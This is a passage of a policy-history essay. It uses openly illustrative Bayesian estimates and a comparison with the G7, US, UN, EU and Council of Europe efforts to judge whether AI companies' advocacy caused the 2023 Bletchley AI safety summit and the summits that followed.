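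The evidence is TIME's report that Sunak invited his visitors to a summit that Britain was already planning. If No 10 did already have a plan, suppose there is a 0.6 chance that a reporter would later publish such a story. If the companies proposed the summit, the chance is lower but not zero, because officials might misremember or flatter themselves, so call it 0.2. The probability that No 10 already had a plan is then:

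(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75 per cent

Only the ratio between 0.6 and 0.2 affects the answer. If the two chances were 0.3 and 0.1, the result would still be 75 per cent.

| Chance of TIME's report if No 10 already planned it | Chance if the companies proposed it | Ratio | Probability that No 10 already planned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 60% |
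| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 86% |
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 10 | 91% |

The 0.2 is the most debatable number. Someone who thinks that TIME's sources were British officials, and that British officials would tell this story whatever had happened, should raise it to something like 0.5. The report then barely changes the starting odds, and the answer falls to about 55 per cent. The starting odds are also debatable. Someone who began by thinking the companies three times as likely to have proposed the summit would end up at 50 per cent.

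Suppose the historians would be twice as likely to claim that the companies argued for a British-led summit if the companies had proposed it than if No 10 had. Their account then lowers the odds in favour of No 10 from 3 to 1 to 3 to 2, a probability of 60 per cent. This assumes that the two accounts are independent, which they may not be.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, caution that researchers who apply explicit Bayesian analysis to qualitative evidence cannot specify the probabilities unambiguously, but they still think it is useful for finding exactly where people disagree. That seems right here, because two people who argue about who thought of the summit could really be disagreeing about how far to trust anonymous officials.

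Establishing what happened at the 24 May meeting might not settle whether the companies influenced the decision to hold a summit. If a Downing Street memo dated 20 May were found to contain a full plan for the summit, the idea could not have originated at that meeting. But OpenAI had met Sunak in February and DeepMind had met him in April, and either conversation could have prompted the memo.

Invented numbers can again illustrate this. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that No 10 already had a plan and, if it did, a 40 per cent chance that earlier talks with a company were decisive in producing it. Suppose too, generously, that the companies were decisive in every case where they proposed the summit on the night. The overall chance that the companies were decisive is then 0.25 + (0.75 × 0.40), or 55 per cent. If the memo turned up and made it certain that No 10 already had a plan, the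 overall chance would fall only to 40 per cent. The result would then depend entirely on the assumption about earlier talks, and there is almost no published evidence for what that figure should be.

### What else was under way

Other governments' work at the time also helps show what would have happened without the companies. If one of their projects was already heading for the same result, the companies' conversations with Sunak matter less. Bletchley brought together the Chinese government and the main AI developers for a summit focused on the danger from the most capable models.

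The rival initiative closest in time was the G7's Hiroshima process, which G7 leaders agreed to set up at their meeting in Japan a few days before Sunak met the chief executives. On 30 October 2023 they published principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Under the code, developers should look for risks that include help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, and models that copy themselves. The G7 therefore had quite a serious safety agenda, but China is not a member.

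In Washington, Vice President Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI on 4 May, nearly three weeks before Sunak's meeting. The White House announced the same day that several developers would let outsiders test their models in public at a hackers' conference that August. On 21 July seven American companies made voluntary commitments to President Biden. They agreed, among other things, to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts, with biological and cyber risks as priorities. Biden obtained these commitments without a summit, and they were at least as detailed as the ones Sunak obtained at Bletchley.

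Biden's executive order on AI came out two days before Bletchley and, unlike anything agreed at the summit, was compulsory. Ritchie and colleagues explain that it required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests to the government.

An American summit would probably have been about something broader. In a speech at the US embassy in London during the Bletchley summit, Harris called for immediate action on "the full spectrum" of AI risks, not only existential ones, Quartz reported. ITPro Today said the summit exposed diverging priorities between Downing Street and the White House. Biden also seems very unlikely to have invited China to a conference on advanced AI a year after cutting the country off from the chips needed to build it.

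The United Nations was the most likely forum for talks that included China. On 18 July 2023 the Security Council held its first debate on AI, including its dangers, with China present and Anthropic's Jack Clark among the speakers. The debate is not fully independent evidence, because Britain arranged it while holding the Council's rotating presidency that month. In October António Guterres, the secretary-general, appointed a 39-member advisory body that included Chinese academics and staff from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. The members served as individuals, and their broad remit included development and human rights. In September 2024 they recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments, and in August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to create both.

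The EU chose to write a law. The European Parliament added general-purpose AI to the draft AI Act in June 2023, according to Ritchie and colleagues. Negotiators later created a category for models that might pose systemic risks, initially those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models then met. The Act came into force in August 2024. European lawmakers therefore didn't need a summit to regulate roughly the models that Sunak's guests had warned about. But a European law gives the Chinese government no role, and the companies can lobby over it and must comply with it, but they don't take part as they would in a summit.

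Older bodies were also working on AI governance, and the organisers promised to build on their efforts, as Computer Weekly's *Bletchley Park to host UK government AI safety summit* (2023) reported. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes Britain's part in negotiating the first treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It also notes that AI companies have since submitted a first set of reports through the OECD, and that many of them are among the sixteen that promised at Seoul to assess and manage their risks. Evidently, other bodies can do at least some of the follow-up work associated with the summits.

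| Forum | Chinese government involved? | Developers involved? | Focus on extreme risks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | No | As the audience for a voluntary code | Partly |
| White House commitments | No | Yes, seven American companies | Partly |
| UN advisory body | Chinese members, but as individuals | A few employees, as individuals | Slight |
| EU AI Act | No | As firms under regulation | Partly, for the largest models |
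| Council of Europe treaty | No | Marginally | No |
| Bletchley | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What this means for each outcome

None of the rivals had all three of Bletchley's features, although each feature could be found elsewhere. Some international summit on AI was close to inevitable, since governments had already met on military AI and were discussing civilian AI in half a dozen places. The release of ChatGPT adequately explains this, and such a summit would have been almost as likely without the companies' private or public advocacy.

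China's presence doesn't seem to have depended on the companies either. Ritchie and colleagues report that hawks in the Conservative Party opposed inviting China, but that Sunak's team invited it anyway because they felt an agreement without it would mean far less. The team did not know whether China would accept. China attended and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but declined to sign the Seoul summit's declaration six months later.

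Bletchley's focus on frontier safety was unusual. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that the summit was unique in taking seriously, at least implicitly, the idea that the leading companies might succeed in building artificial general intelligence. Only Britain made extreme risks the main subject, while other governments were adding them to longer lists of concerns.

Sunak would probably still have called a summit on a similar subject if the private meetings alone had not happened. He would still have had Clifford's advice, the public warnings, the gap that the G7 and the EU had left, and an election to think about. He could have learned what the chief executives feared from newspapers. The private conversations may have reassured him that the companies would attend, but an official could have checked that by phone.

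If the public advocacy is also removed, such a summit becomes less likely than not, though this judgement is fairly uncertain. Sunak would have had Hinton and Bengio on one side and a silent or dismissive industry on the other, with Yann LeCun of Meta calling the fears nonsense. Ministers could easily have decided that the experts disagreed and returned to the growth agenda they had published in March. Several rivals also become weaker evidence in this scenario, because the same companies had been warning Washington and Brussels and may have been the source of some of the language about weapons and self-copying models in the American and G7 texts.

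The later summits depended on Bletchley, so it is even less certain that they would have happened without the companies' advocacy. Without a frontier-safety summit in November 2023, South Korea and France would have had no series to continue. They might well have joined a different one, since the later hosts' reasons had little to do with extinction. In a roughly comparable case, the Netherlands and South Korea started a summit on military AI before the companies' public warnings, and it too had a second meeting, in Seoul in September 2024. Governments seem to turn AI conferences into series without much encouragement, but a series that grew out of the G7 or the military summit would have had different members and probably would not have focused on the most advanced models in its early years.
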